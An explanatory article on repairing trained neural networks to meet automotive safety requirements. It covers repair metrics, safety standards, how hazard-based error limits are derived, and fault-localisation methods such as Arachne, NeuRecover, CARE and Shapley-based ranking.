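# Repairing deep neural networks to meet safety requirements, with applications in automotive perception

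## What does it mean to repair a neural network?

Neural network repair means changing a trained neural network so that it stops making specified errors or meets a stated requirement. The idea comes from software engineering, where automated repair tools search for small changes to a program that make its failing tests pass without breaking the others. A training algorithm sets a neural network's internal numbers, often millions of them, from examples, so there is no faulty handwritten line to correct as there is in an ordinary program. Every network trained this way makes some errors. Repairing one means changing the numbers, the examples used to set them, or the structure that connects them.

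Automotive perception is a leading case for repair because errors can injure people. Perception networks turn images from a car's cameras into a description of its surroundings. A classifier gives one label, such as pedestrian, rider or stop sign, to an image or part of one. A detector draws a box around each object in a whole frame and labels the box. A segmentation network labels every pixel, which lets the car tell where the road ends and the pavement begins. Most repair research deals with classifiers, where an error is a wrong label, and the definitions below follow that case.

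### Layers, weights and training

A deep neural network is a function built in layers, and each layer consists of neurons. A neuron takes the outputs of the previous layer, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. If $v^{(i-1)}$ is the list of outputs from one layer and $W^{(i)}$ the table of weights leading to the next, then

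$$v^{(i)} = \sigma\left(W^{(i)} v^{(i-1)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function. In a classifier the last layer produces one score per class, and the highest score decides the label. SqueezeNet, an image classifier that Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, use as a motivating case, has 18 layers and 727,626 adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards.

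Training sets the weights. The algorithm runs labelled images through the network and computes a loss, usually

$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_w(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $p_w(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the network with weights $w$ assigns to the correct label $y_i$ of image $x_i$. For every weight, the algorithm then works out which small change would lower the loss, moves all the weights a little in that direction, and repeats. Engineers choose the settings of this process, such as the size of each step, and call them hyperparameters. They also hold back a test set of labelled images that training never touches, and measure the finished network on it.

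Training minimises the average loss over all the data. This lowers the overall chance of error but, as *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out, does not constrain the result for any particular image, which causes much of the difficulty of repair.

### The repair problem

SqueezeNet classifies 93.6% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Sotoudeh and Thakur report 18% accuracy on another collection, which contains natural photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong. For example, SqueezeNet labelled a fox squirrel in that collection as a sea lion with 99% confidence. An engineer can gather such images and their correct labels into a failure set, the inputs that the network gets wrong and the repair should correct.

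Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRUNE*, state the task as two objectives. Let $M$ be the original network, $M'$ the repaired one and $F$ the failure set. First, $M'(x) = y$ for every image $x$ in $F$ with correct label $y$. Second, the predictions of $M'$ on the remaining data differ as little as possible from those of $M$. Sotoudeh and Thakur also ask for generalization, meaning that the repaired network should be right on inputs similar to the failures. Without generalization the problem is trivial, because a lookup table added to the network could correct every image in $F$ and change no other prediction. Such a table would be useless on the road, where a camera practically never records the same image twice.

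Generalising a repair to similar inputs conflicts with leaving the network's other behaviour unchanged, because nobody has defined precisely which inputs count as similar. A patch (the set of changes that a repair applies) that lets the network recognise more unseen pedestrians may also make it mistake some riders for pedestrians. *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) reports this trade-off in a classifier of small everyday pictures that often mistook cats for dogs. The paper's tool, Arachne, adjusts a few weights in the last layer. On 10,000 unseen test images, it corrected about 90 cats on average and made the classifier misclassify about 51 dogs that it had previously classified correctly.

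Researchers also disagree somewhat about what "leaving the rest alone" should mean. For Sotoudeh and Thakur, the repaired network should behave the same as the old one on dissimilar inputs, which preserves its errors as well as its correct outputs. For a car, it is more useful to require only that the network stay right wherever it was right, and to welcome the correction of unrelated errors. An input that the network handled correctly before the repair but gets wrong afterwards is a regression.

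Few methods guarantee all of these objectives. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as *trying* to make the network correct on the given errors, and most tools are best-effort. Provable repair, which mathematically guarantees the first objective, is a separate line of work.

### Why retraining is hard to steer

The obvious remedy is to collect more images of the kind the network fails on and train again. Engineers can retrain at length on the original data plus the new images, or they can fine-tune, which means continuing the training briefly on selected data. Sotoudeh and Thakur object that retraining takes days or weeks and that the original data may no longer exist. These problems may matter less to a carmaker with its own data and computers, but it is harder to control what the network learns from retraining,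 and a larger budget does not solve that.

A neural network uses the same weights for many inputs, so changing a weight to correct the output for one input can also change the output for others. Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a network that has one input $x$, one output and three neurons in between. For $x$ above zero, it computes $-x + \text{ReLU}(x - 1)$, where the second term is zero until $x$ passes 1. Changing a single weight from 1 to 2 gives $-x + \text{ReLU}(2x - 1)$. This moves the output at $x = 1.5$ from $-1$ to $0.5$, but it also moves the output at $x = 0.75$ from $-0.75$ to $-0.25$, although the altered neuron contributed nothing there before the change. Retraining changes every weight at once, and *Techniques for Effectively and Efficiently Mitigating Risks by Misperception of Image Recognition* (National Institute of Informatics, 2023), a Japanese account of repair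 for driving systems, describes the parameters as being "shuffled".

Fine-tuning on the failures alone can also make the network worse on the old images, because the loss no longer includes them. Researchers call this drawdown, or catastrophic forgetting. The results depend heavily on the hyperparameters, and a failed attempt does not show that other settings would have failed, so engineers work by trial and error.

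Two neural networks can have nearly the same error rate but get different images wrong. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained the same network design twice on the same ImageNet data. The first network got 30.24% of images wrong and the second 30.29%, yet 6.44% of all images were ones the first got right and the second got wrong. *ELODI* (2022) reports that such flips typically include high-confidence mistakes, so they need not be borderline cases.

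Yan and colleagues started each training run from scratch. Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights, so it should disturb the network less. Sohn and colleagues tested something closer to fine-tuning. They took a picture classifier that they had deliberately under-trained and continued its training on five images of cats that it had mistaken for dogs, together with 200 images that it already classified correctly. Averaged over thirty runs, this corrected 549 of the 10,000 test images and broke 452 that had been classified correctly before. Among the automobiles, it corrected about 3 and broke about 80, though the five failures used for retraining were all cats. This spread of damage to unrelated classes is more informative than the total of 452, which is a poor guide to what a careful team would see. Sohn and colleagues concede that this form of retraining is too simplistic, and an under-trained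 network probably changes more easily than a finished one.

### What a repair changes

Neural network repair in the strict sense starts from a trained network. Some errors, however, originate in the training program. For example, an engineer may have set the step size too high or given the network too few layers. The remedy is then to correct the source code and train a new network. *Repairing DNN Architecture* (2023) distinguishes this source-level repair from changing the weights of an existing network. The distinction is not entirely clear, because AutoTrainer, one of the better-known tools, continues training an existing network with corrected hyperparameters, yet You et al. count it as program repair and exclude it from their study.

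You et al. sort 36 methods in that field by the part of the network each treats as the source of the error.

- **Whole model** (11 methods). The fault lies in the data or in the course of training, so the method retrains or fine-tunes the network, usually on added or specially chosen images. Any weight may move.
- **Layer** (11 methods). One layer has learned poorly, or the structure is unsuitable. The method changes that layer or adds a piece to the network.
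- **Neuron** (14 methods). A limited set of neurons or weights is responsible. The method first finds them, a step known as fault localisation, and then looks for better values.

Neuron-level and whole-model methods differ greatly in scale. When repairing a model that mistook cats for dogs, Arachne, a neuron-level method, selected an average of between five and six weights per run. A narrower patch would presumably break fewer correct predictions but also fix fewer errors, and in You and colleagues' tests, whole-model methods did fix the most errors and break the most correct predictions on average.

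The vocabulary varies between papers. *Repairing DNN Architecture* uses "model-level" for any change to trained weights, including Arachne's, while You and colleagues reserve the term for the whole-model group. In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2023) instead divide the field by whether the repair centres on the training program, the data or the model.

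### Measuring a repair

Take a test set of $N$ images with correct labels $y_i$, and let $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Accuracy after the repair is the share of all test images that the repaired network gets right:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[M'(x_i) = y_i]$$

The repair rate is the share of previously wrong test images that are right after the repair:

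$$\text{Repair rate} = \frac{\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[M(x_i) \neq y_i \text{ and } M'(x_i) = y_i]}{\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[M(x_i) \neq y_i]}$$

The negative flip rate, which follows Yan and colleagues, is the share of all test images that turn from right to wrong:

$$\text{Negative flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[M(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } M'(x_i) \neq y_i]$$

Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 test images wrong, and a repair fixes 30 of them but breaks 12 others.

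| | Right after repair | Wrong after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Right before (900) | 888 | 12 |
| Wrong before (100) | 30 | 70 |

The repaired network is right on 888 + 30 = 918 images, so accuracy rises from 90% to 91.8%. The repair rate is 30/100, or 30%, and the negative flip rate is 12/1,000, or 1.2%. One equation ties the figures together:

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \text{repair rate} \times \text{old error rate} - \text{negative flip rate}$$

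Here that is 0.30 × 0.10 − 0.012 = 0.018.

A change in accuracy shows only the difference between the number of images a repair fixes and the number it breaks. A repair that fixed 18 images and broke none would also end at 91.8%, as would one that fixed all 100 and broke 82. The accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these repairs, even though the 12 broken images in the example might all be pedestrians that the car used to recognise. The retraining by Sohn and colleagues raised accuracy by about one percentage point, but its negative flip rate was 4.5%.

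The formula that You et al. print for the repair rate divides by all $N$ test images, but their results cannot have come from it. They report a repair rate above 70% for one method on a digit classifier that was already right on 97.90% of its test images, and dividing by $N$ would cap the rate at 2.1%. The method raised accuracy by about 1.2 points with a negative flip rate of 0.39%, so the equation above implies that it fixed roughly three quarters of the previously wrong images, which is consistent with the reported rate.

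Which images are counted matters just as much. Sohn and colleagues compute their repair rate on the failing inputs given to the tool, so it shows whether the repair fixed those inputs but not whether it generalises to others. They likewise compute a "break rate" on the 200 correctly classified images used in the repair. For the retrained classifier that rate was 1%, but on the unseen test images the same retraining caused errors on 452 of some 7,000 that had been classified correctly, or more than 6%.

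Nakagawa and colleagues, most of them at Fujitsu, repaired a network that sorts pictures of cars into seven classes and is intended for security use, not driving. When they targeted partly hidden cars, they kept overall accuracy from falling, but the network misclassified some images it had previously classified correctly. Requiring no such regressions in either the training or the test data could reduce the number of repaired images to one or zero.

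Repair rate and negative flip rate also weight every image equally. Mistaking a train for a bus counts as much as mistaking a pedestrian for a rider, though in a car one error may lead to much more harm than the other.

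## How does a road hazard become a requirement on a perception network?

A wrong label causes harm only through what the car does next, so engineers start from a road scene when they write a perception requirement. They suppose that the network makes a specific error in that scene, and work out how the car would react and who could be hurt. Then they grade the danger and decide how often they can accept the error. Each kind of error, such as mistaking a pedestrian for a rider, is called a misperception type, and its grade is called a risk level.

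### One scene, worked through

*eAIプロジェクト 自動運転の安全性に向けたAI修正技術* (roughly, "AI repair techniques for safe automated driving"), a poster by Ishikawa, Arcaini and Yoshioka, includes a short hazard table that follows this chain. The poster comes from Japan's Engineerable AI (eAI) project, whose researchers analysed the effects of perception errors with car companies and safety experts. Two of the table's rows read as follows:

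| Misperception type | Scene | Hazard | Risk level | Measured error | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian taken for motorcycle rider | Pedestrian ahead of the car | The car does not brake and hits the pedestrian | 5 | 4% | Yes |
| Motorcycle rider taken for pedestrian | Vehicle close behind the car | The car brakes needlessly and the vehicle behind runs into it | 3 | 35% | No |

In the top row, a pedestrian is in front of the car and the network reports a motorcycle rider. The planning software presumably expects a motorcycle to keep moving with the traffic, so it does not brake, and the car hits the pedestrian. If the network instead mistakes a motorcycle rider for a pedestrian, the car brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there. This second hazard is less serious because it is dangerous only when another vehicle is following closely, and a rear-end collision usually does less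 harm than hitting a pedestrian.

The table shows whether each error rate passed, but not the limits. The 4% rate passed and the 35% rate failed, so the limit for the more serious error must be at least 4%, and the limit for the other must be below 35%. The camera records the same person many times, and a single wrong label may not affect the braking, so a 4% error rate doesn't mean that the car hits one pedestrian in 25. A repair has to lower the 35% rate without raising the 4% rate above its limit.

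### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of cars, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) describes how the standard grades them. For each hazard, engineers estimate how often the situation arises, how well the driver could control it and how severe the outcome might be. These estimates determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most critical. Anything less critical than A is graded QM, for ordinary quality management. A self-driving car's failure to brake for a pedestrian would presumably be graded near the top of the scale, because pedestrians are common in towns, the impact can kill and nobody may be ready to take over.

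An ASIL sets how rigorously engineers must develop and check a component, but not how often a network may be wrong. Some of the prescribed checks also suit networks badly, because inspecting the source code or measuring how much of it the tests run reveals little about a function whose behaviour comes from millions of weights.

A network can mistake a pedestrian for a rider even when it runs exactly as its developers built it. ISO 21448 covers this case under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, explain that the standard deals with hazards from functional insufficiencies, meaning limits in what a fault-free system can do. Developers have to understand those limits and the conditions that expose them, validate that the remaining risk from unknown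 scenarios is acceptable, and monitor the system after release. The manufacturer has to decide what level of risk is acceptable and defend the choice.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) argues that AI components rated only QM under ISO 26262 can still contribute to hazards under ISO 21448 (SOTIF), and that developers of driver assistance should therefore examine them too.

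Two newer documents address machine learning directly. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It lists properties a network should have, such as robustness and generalisation, and recommends measures such as redundancy, robustness tests and added training data. The American standard ANSI/UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough. It also lists weaknesses specific to neural networks and requires a rigorous justification for every safety claim.

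None of the four standards sets a maximum rate at which a network may mistake pedestrians for riders. A universal figure would be hard to defend, because the tolerable rate depends on the car's speed, its other sensors and its operational design domain (the roads, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to work). The manufacturer has to derive the rate for its own vehicle.

### Working back to the cause

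A hazard table starts from a wrong output, but engineers repairing a network also need to know where that output came from. In 2020 Willers and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch listed nine "safety concerns" about deep learning, including training data that poorly matches the real world, overconfident predictions and sloppy labels. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) expanded the list to fourteen and sorted the concerns into four groups: the open world in which the car drives, the data, the network's own characteristics, and how engineers evaluate the network.

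Each safety concern fits into the cause-and-effect model of ISO 21448. For example, a network's training data may lack a certain design of sign that orders drivers to stop. This gap is the safety concern, and it leaves the network with an insufficiency that stays hidden until such a sign, the triggering condition, appears. The car may then drive on if the network fails to recognise the sign, but nothing dangerous happens if the network mistakes it for a different sign that also orders drivers to stop. A requirement therefore has to distinguish between types of misperception.

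Abrecht and colleagues also warn against correcting a wrong output without considering its cause. A network might miss a stop sign because of a sticker made to fool it, or because its training data didn't include that design of sign. The output is the same in both cases, but training on more pictures of the unfamiliar sign would probably do little against the sticker.

A sticker can also be a deliberate attack, which ISO 26262 does not cover. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, therefore propose a workflow that combines the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 with the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for automotive cybersecurity. They assume a car that can drive itself at least under some conditions. The analysts first define the system, in this case a camera-based perception module, and examine how its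 functions could degrade and which of its assets need protection. They then list accidental hazards and deliberate threats. They assign each hazard an ASIL based on severity, exposure and controllability, and each threat a risk level based on its impact and the feasibility of the attack. Finally, they set safety goals for the hazards and decide how to treat each threat.

Pavlitska and colleagues applied the workflow to five general limitations of neural networks. They rated poor generalisation and poor robustness as serious for both safety and security. Implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air, mattered less for safety but more for security, since an attacker could provoke them. They list retraining as a treatment when the data on the road drift away from the training data, but they also rate manipulated training images as a high risk because an attacker could insert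 them easily. A carmaker that repairs a network by retraining it on pictures from its customers' cars may therefore expose it to manipulated images while correcting for the drift.

The ratings are the three researchers' own judgement, as they acknowledge, and do not come from accident data or a panel of experts. The safety goals are also general. Developers can use a goal such as "ensure reliable detection" in unfamiliar conditions to identify a concern, but no test could show that a network has met it.

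### How a limit gets its number

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) derives numerical requirements for a neural network from one hazard. The example is a function that keeps a car centred in its lane on a US highway, using a network that finds lane markings in the camera image. The hazard is an unintended departure from the lane.

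- **Vehicle.** The car is 1.8 m wide, the lane 3.7 m, and the speed 31 m/s. The car must stay within the safe drivable area with a failure probability below $10^{-8}$ per hour, or one failure in 100 million hours.
- **Perception.** The estimate of the car's sideways position may be wrong by more than 0.66 m for at most 143 consecutive frames. The probability of breaking this rule must not exceed $4.7 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour.
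- **Network.** Accuracy must be at least 0.889, recall above 0.910 and precision above 0.995. Recall is the share of real lane markings that the network finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real.

The step from perception to network is the difficult one. A single bad frame does no harm, but a run of 143 might, so the calculation looks for an error rate per frame at which such runs are rare enough. Shahbeigi and colleagues allow a run a probability of $6 \times 10^{-10}$. If frames failed independently with probability $p$, the condition would be $p^{143} < 6 \times 10^{-10}$, and a network that was wrong in 86% of frames would pass. That is absurd, because successive frames look alike and a network that fails on one will probably fail on the next. The paper therefore assumes that the failure probability grows by a factor of 1.05 from frame to frame. Its result matches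 the product

$$\prod_{i=0}^{142} \left(1.05^{\,i}\, p\right) < 6 \times 10^{-10}, \quad\text{which gives}\quad p < 0.027.$$

A maximum error rate of 2.7% means an accuracy of at least 0.973. The paper relaxes this minimum to 0.889, citing safeguards elsewhere in the system and offline validation results, but still uses the 2.7% to derive the limits on recall and precision.

These figures are less exact than they look. The growth factor is an assumption, and a different factor would give a different limit. The model also cannot be literally true, because the "probability" of failure in the product above passes 100% after about 75 frames. The derivation is still useful because an assessor can see and challenge each assumption, which is impossible with only a target such as 97% accuracy.

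Shahbeigi and colleagues add that a failure that recurs every time the same conditions return is unacceptable, however low the error rate. If the network always fails on a certain type of worn marking, its probability of failure on a road with that marking is 1, however rare such roads are. Developers must eliminate these failures before release, and they must go back through the safety process if validation turns up any reproducible failure. Repair tools are designed for this situation, since they start from a set of known failures.

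### Three ways to write the requirement

The obvious requirement, "recognise every pedestrian", cannot be written as a rule about pixel values. A network receives a small colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels as a list of 30,000 numbers, each between 0 and 255. The number of possible pictures has more than 72,000 digits. Nobody can specify which of them show a pedestrian, and a rule that did so would be a perfect pedestrian recogniser, so there would be no need to train a network. Willers and colleagues give this difficulty as a reason for using deep learning.

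*Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (2023) points out that, in practice, engineers use labelled datasets in place of the missing definition. These datasets do not show which errors are dangerous. Engineers can add that information in several ways, and their choice affects which repair methods they can use.

**A limit on the error rate for each misperception type.** For the hazard on the eAI poster, the requirement would be

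$$\Pr\left[\,M(x) = \text{rider} \mid y = \text{pedestrian}\,\right] \leq \varepsilon,$$

where $M(x)$ is the network's label for image $x$, $y$ is the correct label and $\varepsilon$ is the limit. People decide which images show pedestrians, and a test set provides an estimate of the rate. Almost any repair method can work towards such a limit, whether it retrains the whole network or adjusts a few weights, because it needs only failures to correct and separate images for checking the result. The check is statistical and applies only to conditions that the test images represent.

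The engineers must also decide which pedestrians count towards the error rate. Willers and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 30 km/h that misses a pedestrian 500 m away. Standard metrics treat this error like missing someone directly in front of the car. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance* proposes counting an object only if the car would have to react to it under minimum rules of behaviour, and leaning towards inclusion when the situation is uncertain. This changes the denominator of the error rate, so a figure such as 4% has a different meaning.

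In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu and colleagues (2022) propose basing the requirement on human performance. If a change to an image, such as added blur, does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the network's either. Experiments measure how much degradation people can tolerate, and the network must tolerate the same amount. Engineers do not have to define a pedestrian, and they can produce new test cases by degrading images whose labels they already know. This approach particularly suits retraining on degraded images, though a method that adjusts selected weights could also use the failures found in these tests. The requirement covers only the effect of degradation, so a network that confuses scooter riders with pedestrians in clear images could still meet it.

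**A formal specification over a region of inputs.** Here the requirement takes the form

$$\text{for all } x \in R:\; M(x) = \text{stop sign},$$

where $R$ might contain every version of one photograph between its original brightness and a brightness 10% higher. An image in $R$ with any other label is a counterexample, an input that shows that the network violates the specification. Tests can only sample the region, whereas a proof can cover all of it. Provable repair requires a specification of this kind, or at least a finite list of inputs with their permitted outputs. The weakness lies in $R$. Engineers can define brighter versions of one photograph mathematically, but they cannot define the region of all stop signs for the same reason that they cannot define all pedestrians.

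A formal requirement can also concern the perception system's outputs rather than the input pixels. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) presents a logic for statements about detected objects in space and time. One could use it to require, for instance, that a pedestrian who is still in view does not disappear from the detections between one frame and the next. Software can check recorded drives against such a rule and collect the violations for a repair. This proves nothing about unrecorded drives, but it catches errors that counting wrong labels in single images would miss.

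### From twelve error types to one score

A repair that reduces one type of misperception may worsen another, so the eAI project needed a way to judge the overall result. According to the National Institute of Informatics, a working group that included practitioners from car companies and other firms defined a prototype benchmark that sorts 12 misperception types into three risk levels and combines them in a single risk score. Researchers could then use this score to evaluate repaired networks. The poster's levels of 3 and 5 evidently belong to a different scale, and the project says it iterated on its benchmarks, so neither version looks like a settled industry standard.

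A single score makes it easy to rank repairs, but it can hide a dangerous trade-off. Suppose, for illustration, that the score multiplied each error rate on the poster by its risk level and summed the results. The two rows would give 5 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.35 = 1.25. A repair that cut the needless-braking error from 35% to 25% but raised the missed-pedestrian error from 4% to 9% would lower the score to 1.20. This would count as an improvement, even though the car would miss more than twice as many pedestrians. Changing the weights would change which trade-offs improve the score, but it would still allow some. A score of this type therefore needs a separate limit for each of the most serious errors.

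### Checking an existing driving system

Engineers can also apply the chain to existing software. *Safety of Perception System for Automated Driving* (2022) did this for the perception system of Apollo 7.0, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. The study considered only driving on a 3.4-kilometre stretch of the A270, a Dutch highway. It described the operating conditions there, then analysed and graded the hazards to set safety goals for the whole car. It then used fault trees to pass these goals down to individual components. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as a collision, and branches into the combinations of failures that could cause it.

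The resulting requirements fall into two groups, one for conventional software and one for machine learning components. For each requirement, the authors listed suitable design choices, searched Apollo's perception software and related material for them, and recorded a verdict with reasons. These verdicts concern the design, so a system can satisfy a design requirement by including a second sensor to catch missed pedestrians, for example, even if its network still mistakes pedestrians for riders more often than the limit allows.

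## How are the causes of a network's errors located?

When a network exceeds one of its error limits, engineers have to find out what produces the errors before they can make a targeted change. In an ordinary program, this search can lead to a single faulty line. Each test runs only some of the lines, so a programmer can look for a line that runs in the failing tests but not in the passing ones, read it and see the mistake. In a neural network, nearly every weight takes part in every output, and nobody can tell whether a weight is wrong by reading it. Fault localisation, the search for the data, layers, neurons or weights that contribute most to a set of errors, can therefore only rank candidates.

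Vares and Johnson (2025), in *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair*, attribute wrong predictions to a combination of the network's structure, the input data and the interactions among neurons. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022) point out in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* that all the neurons may contribute to a single wrong decision, but that modifying all of them is unlikely to help. Sohn and colleagues observe that no benchmark can list the causes of a network's errors, because the errors emerge from training. Engineers therefore cannot check a ranking of suspected causes against a known answer. They can also look for causes in the data by grouping the images on which the network fails, but the methods below locate causes inside the trained network.

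### Two scores for each weight

Arachne, the tool by Sohn and colleagues, considers only the weights that lead into the last layer. Each of these weights connects a neuron $i$ to the score $s_j$ of one class $j$. If $v_i$ is the neuron's output, the weight $w_{ij}$ receives two scores, both computed on the failure set:

$$\text{gradient} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j}\, v_i, \qquad \text{forward impact} = v_i\, w_{ij}.$$

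The gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to a weight measures how strongly a small change to the weight would alter the loss on the failures. For a weight that connects a neuron to the score $s_j$ of class $j$, each failure contributes the neuron's activation times $\partial L/\partial s_j$. With the usual loss for classifiers, $\partial L/\partial s_j$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $j$, minus 1 if $j$ is the correct class. For an image of a pedestrian, suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.7 to rider and 0.2 to pedestrian. Then $\partial L/\partial s_j$ is 0.7 for rider, −0.8 for pedestrian, and at most 0.1 for any other class. The largest gradients, in absolute value, therefore tend to belong to weights that connect strongly active neurons to the scores of the two confused classes.

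The forward impact is the amount that the connection adds to the class score. Sohn and colleagues use both scores because the weight with the largest impact on an output is not necessarily the one responsible for the error. They don't add the scores together, which would require deciding how much of one is worth how much of the other. Arachne instead keeps every weight that no other weight beats on both scores, a set known as the Pareto front. Take four weights with these scores:

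| Weight | Gradient | Forward impact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | stays |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | stays |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | drops out |
| D | 0.1 | 0.9 | stays |

Weight C is excluded because B beats it on both scores. No weight beats A, B or D on both, so the search for new values covers these three.

Before this comparison, Arachne makes a shortlist using the gradient alone, with 20 weights for each failing image. The length of the shortlist affects the result. If it held only three of the four weights above, D would be left out of the comparison, and only A and B would remain.

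### Comparing failures with successes

Arachne computes both scores on failures only, so it may select weights that the network also needs for images it gets right. Software testers deal with the same problem by counting how often each line runs in failing and in passing tests, a technique called spectrum-based fault localisation. For a network, the count concerns neurons. If a neuron is active on $f$ of the $F$ failing images and on $p$ of the correctly classified ones, a common formula from software testing gives it the suspicion score

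$$\frac{f}{\sqrt{F\,(f+p)}}.$$

With ten failures, a neuron that is active on nine of them and on 16 correct images scores 0.57. A neuron that is active on all ten failures and on 990 correct images scores only 0.10, because it is active on almost every image. This approach suits neurons less well than lines of code, because a neuron's output is a number, while a line of code either runs or does not. Engineers have to choose a threshold above which a neuron counts as active, and the count does not reflect how active it was.

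NeuRecoverLite, which Nakagawa and colleagues applied to Fujitsu's car pictures, makes a similar comparison without a threshold. It ranks the weights by gradient and by forward impact, once on failing images and once on correctly classified ones. A weight becomes a suspect if it is among the top weights in both rankings for the failures but not in both rankings for the successes.

The number of suspected weights selected for repair also affects how many regressions the repair causes. In one series of repairs, Nakagawa and colleagues tried 16, 32, 53 and 76 weights, with ten runs each. Repairing 32 weights caused the fewest regressions, so selecting fewer weights is not always safer.

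NeuRecoverLite is a simplified version of a tool that also uses the network's training history. Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022), in *NeuRecover*, start from the idea that an error should be easier to correct if the network once got the image right. Training runs through the data many times, and engineers can save the weights after each pass as a checkpoint. NeuRecover compares the finished network with an earlier checkpoint, which in the published tests came from one pass before the end. It collects the images that the network has since lost (right then, wrong now) and those it has gained (wrong then, right now), and selects

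$$\left(B_{\text{lost}} \cap F_{\text{lost}} \cap W_{\text{diff}}\right) \setminus \left(B_{\text{gained}} \cap F_{\text{gained}}\right).$$

Here $B$ and $F$ are the sets of weights with the highest gradient and the highest forward impact, respectively, for each group of images, and $W_{\text{diff}}$ contains the weights that changed most between the two checkpoints. The method therefore selects weights that changed a lot late in training and that matter for the images the network got worse on, but not for those it got better on.

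This comparison requires a saved history, which Fujitsu's own field project did not have. It also gives no direct clue about an image that the network never got right. The published version examines only fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. It would miss a fault in the convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights across the picture and perform much of the computation in image networks.

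### Probes, interventions and shares of the blame

Engineers can use gradients and counts to rank the parts of a network by how they behave on chosen images. They can also find out what information a group of neurons carries by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the image from the outputs of one layer. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains that if the probe can predict the property, the layer contains that information. The repair tool INNER uses probing to estimate how much individual neurons contribute to an unwanted behaviour.

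A probe alone establishes only a correlation. It might detect from a layer's activations whether a person is standing next to a motorcycle, even if the network does not use this information to classify the person as a pedestrian or a rider. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) calls this a critical limitation, since the detected information may merely accompany features that the network does use.

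To find out whether a neuron matters, one can force its output to a chosen value and watch what happens. CARE, the tool by Sun, Sun and colleagues, builds its ranking on such interventions. Its basic measure is the average causal effect, which for a variable $x$ with two settings and an outcome $y$ is

$$\text{ACE} = \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid do(x=1)\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid do(x=0)\,].$$

The symbol $do$ means that someone sets $x$ to a value instead of waiting for it to take that value. In a drug trial, $x$ would be the treatment and $y$ the recovery. In a network, $x$ is a neuron, whose output can take a range of values instead of two, and $y$ is an output related to the unwanted behaviour. CARE estimates the effect of every hidden neuron, ranks the neurons by effect and passes the top 10% to the repair step, a much wider selection than Arachne's handful of weights.

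Interventions differ from gradients mainly in the size of the change they test. A ReLU neuron whose input sum is just below zero has a gradient of zero, but a larger increase would switch it on and could change the label. Sun and colleagues prefer interventions for another reason: in their view, gradients rest on statistical correlation and so might flag neurons that accompany the defect without causing it. This objection goes too far, because a gradient comes from the network's own equations and gives the effect of a real, though very small, change.

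Forcing one neuron at a time has a blind spot of its own. Suppose that either of two neurons is enough to turn a pedestrian into a rider. Switching off one of them changes nothing, because the other still produces the error, so both appear innocent. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who cooperate, avoids this. It averages a neuron's contribution over all the groups of other neurons that it could join:

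$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ neurons and $v(S)$ is the output when only the neurons in $S$ are working. In the example, each neuron causes the whole error if it is added first and none of it if it is added second, so each receives half the blame.

Calculating exact Shapley values is infeasible for a real network, since a layer of 1,000 neurons has $2^{1000}$ possible groups. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) presents SHARPEN, which uses an approximation called Deep SHAP. Deep SHAP compares the neurons' outputs with reference values and estimates all the Shapley values in one backward pass through the network. SHARPEN first ranks the layers, then the neurons within the most suspicious layers.

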